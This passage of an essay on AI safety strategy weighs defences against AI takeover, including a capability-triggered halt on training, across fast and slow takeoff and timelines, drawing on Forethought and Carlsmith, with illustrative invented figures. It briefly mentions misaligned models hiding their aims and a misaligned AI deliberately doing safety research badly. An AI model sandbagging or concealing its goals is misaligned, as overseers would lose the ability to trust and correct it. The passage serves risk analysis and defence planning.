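Nobody knows which of the three cases is real, so the choice between defences depends on how likely each one is. Compare the defences in the table with the ability to halt training. Officials could use this ability when computing power or measured performance passes a limit, without waiting for an incident. Suppose it gains 4 points if there is little warning and 1.5 if there is a short warning, and costs the same as the other defences. If *p* is the probability of little warning, and the only alternative is a short warning, the ability to halt is the better choice when

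$$4p+1.5(1-p)>1.6p+5.8(1-p)$$

This is true once *p* is above about 64%. Someone whose estimate rises from 30% to 50% should still choose the defences in the table, but someone whose estimate rises by less, from 60% to 70%, should switch. The switch gains only about 0.4 points, though, so a wrong choice near 64% does little harm.

Finding out which case is real would be very valuable. At 50%, the better choice gains 3.7 points on average. If people could learn the answer first, they would choose correctly each time and gain 4.9. Research on whether misaligned models hide their aims can't fully settle the question, but even a partial answer helps people choose better.

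People who can divide their money between the two defences can manage with a much rougher estimate of the probability of little warning. Suppose half the money buys 70% of each defence's benefit, because the cheapest and most useful steps come first, and the benefits add up. If the probability of little warning is 50%, paying for half of each defence gains 4.5 points, more than paying for all of either one. Dividing the money is the best of the three options whenever that probability is between about 23% and 98%, so people with quite different forecasts can reasonably support the same mixture of work. The result would be weaker if the defences overlapped, or if a half-finished system for halting training could not halt anything.

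In *Broad Timelines*, Ord says he thinks there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world. He thinks this uncertainty matters even more for the whole portfolio of work than for any one person's work. One researcher can focus entirely on a fast takeoff if others are preparing for a slow one.

### Work for fast cases and work for slow ones

A scenario deserves more work if it is likely and if extra work would achieve a lot in it. Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the second factor leverage in its rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). The note compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. These are dates rather than takeoff speeds, but according to the note, takeoff is likely to be slower if automation comes later. One reason is that if improvements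 are harder to find, automated research will take longer to arrive and progress after it will be slower too.

If the risk comes early and takeoff is fast, each person already working on the problem makes more difference, because few governments or large donors will have had time to get involved. In a slow takeoff, AI companies will encounter many alignment problems in the products they sell and will have commercial reasons to fix the obvious ones. In that case, early work is most useful on problems the companies would leave alone, such as misbehaviour their customers never see.

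The risk is often more tractable in the slow case. Forethought expects institutions to get more notice, and people may have longer to use trusted AI workers before more dangerous systems arrive. Resources can also grow. The note puts the effective altruism community's past growth at 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by about two to six between 2027 and 2035.

Which timelines to plan for also depends on what a person can offer. According to Forethought, experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably concentrate on the shorter ones. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well by 2027, because new organisations have to hire and train people, so donors may achieve more by planning for somewhat later dates. Forethought places the greatest leverage for reducing takeover risk on timelines of 2 to 10 years, with direct work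 towards the short end and funding towards the long end.

This conclusion depends partly on how good the future would be without a takeover, which has little to do with defences. Forethought estimates that if people avoid a takeover, the future is worth 30% to 50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, mainly because a faster transition is more likely to leave extreme power in a few hands. At the upper figure, if the two timelines are equally likely, cutting takeover risk by 1 point on the 2035 timeline does as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points on the 2027 one. If the 2027 timeline is twice as likely as the 2035 one, a cut of 0.75 points there is enough. Readers who don't accept these estimates of the future's value can compare the reductions in risk directly.

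People who prepare for a fast takeoff will still have time to change their plans if it turns out to be slow, but people who prepare for a slow one may not have time if it turns out to be fast. This is a good reason to do urgent work first, but it doesn't justify putting off everything else, because agreements between countries can take many years and it will be a long time before a student recruited today leads a research team.

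Better security inside AI companies is useful whether takeoff is fast or slow, so it avoids much of this choice. A campaign to get junior politicians elected, by contrast, helps only if they have years to rise.

### Letting AI build the defences

If AI can build defences much faster than people can, waiting looks better. *AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the research that makes AI still more capable. In the other, developers use AI they can safely control to improve safety, which lets them use the next generation safely too. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capability loop or to help people restrain it.

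The work includes alignment research, which he considers the most important use and discusses in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. AI could also secure software, watch for rogue agents, forecast danger, and help countries find agreements they can each verify. If AI greatly speeds up capability research while safety research stays at human speed, he thinks people will probably lose control quickly unless they heavily restrain AI development.

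The best time for this is what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve defences radically but existing defences leave it no way to disempower humanity. AI could pass through this range quickly. Suppose that, on the invented score from the discussion of takeoff, AI becomes useful enough at 16 and could take over at 64.

| | Score doubles every four months | Each doubling takes half as long as the last (*γ* = 2, first doubling twelve months) |
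|---|---|---|
| Time between 16 and 64 | 8 months | about 5 weeks |
| Extra time if better defences raise the takeover level to 128 | 4 months | about 6 days |
| Extra time from a three-month halt at 16 | 3 months | 3 months |

On the steady curve, stronger defences add more time than the halt does. On the accelerating curve, they add less than a week, while the halt more than triples the time available. The faster AI research speeds itself up, the more a plan to build defences with AI depends on the ability to stop.

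Carlsmith says it isn't clear that people will get to use a sweet spot. AI may already be able to take over by the time it can help enough with safety research. People may not be able to judge its safety work, or a misaligned AI may deliberately do that work badly while doing other work well. The useful abilities could also arrive too late if AI automates capability research well before safety research.

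Some recent evidence supports this last worry. Models did badly when METR had them design new evaluations of AI. Cybersecurity looks different, because AI already finds software flaws faster than people can repair them. Carlsmith allows that different kinds of defence may have different sweet spots, and the one for finding flaws has probably begun already.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that the framework describes one developer, while everyone's survival depends on what every developer does. Carlsmith replied that he had discussed this elsewhere and left it out for simplicity. The objection still matters for timing, because a careful company could stop in the sweet spot and do excellent safety work while a rival passed straight through it. The company would need a way to share its defences or persuade the rival to stop too.

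Carlsmith reports that MIRI's leaders, as of early 2024, objected more fundamentally to the plan because they thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, which would take a long time and so require a long halt. Carlsmith thinks this may prove necessary, but that it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI assistance before seriously trying to use it. His position seems reasonable as long as the attempt does not become the reason to build more dangerous systems.

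The prospect of AI help changes which early work is useful. A research programme that humans can't finish in time may still be worth starting. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand an incomplete programme to AIs later, and that without one they would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. Work that helps people check the results is probably even more valuable, because an AI's safety proposals, however many, are little help if nobody can tell which are good.

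### Defences prepared now and used later

Many defences do not have to be fully in place before a warning. A government can sign contracts for masks that it will buy only in an emergency. A company can rehearse disconnecting its agents, and legislators can draft a law and agree on what evidence would lead them to vote on it. This preparation costs less than the full defence and raises *q*.

Suppose preparation raises *q* from 0.3 to 0.8 in the short-warning case. The risk then falls by 4 points compared with waiting unprepared, about 70% of the reduction from building everything early. If preparation costs a fifth as much as building everything early, it is better value for a government with a limited budget. But if people act on the warning only half the time, *q* rises only to 0.4, and the reduction in risk shrinks to 0.8 points.

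The same doubt applies to plans to race ahead now and slow down at the sweet spot. A month's halt achieves more when AI can use the month to improve defences, so if people will tolerate only so much delay, there is some logic in saving it for then. But Carlsmith points out that their tolerance may not be fixed. Early restraint could make later restraint easier, because people would have practised coordinating, built some of the means of enforcement and made such policies seem normal. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who promises to slow down at the last possible second, partly because racing creates momentum.

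OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 suggest that practice may help, but one company's decisions about its own models are weak evidence of whether rivals would stop together.

A plan that starts only after an incident does nothing about the part of the risk that comes without warning. A halt triggered when a measurement crosses a set limit can cover some of that part. But if developers set the limit low enough to allow for late or disputed measurements, they would sometimes stop when there was no danger, and each false alarm would make the next halt harder to defend.
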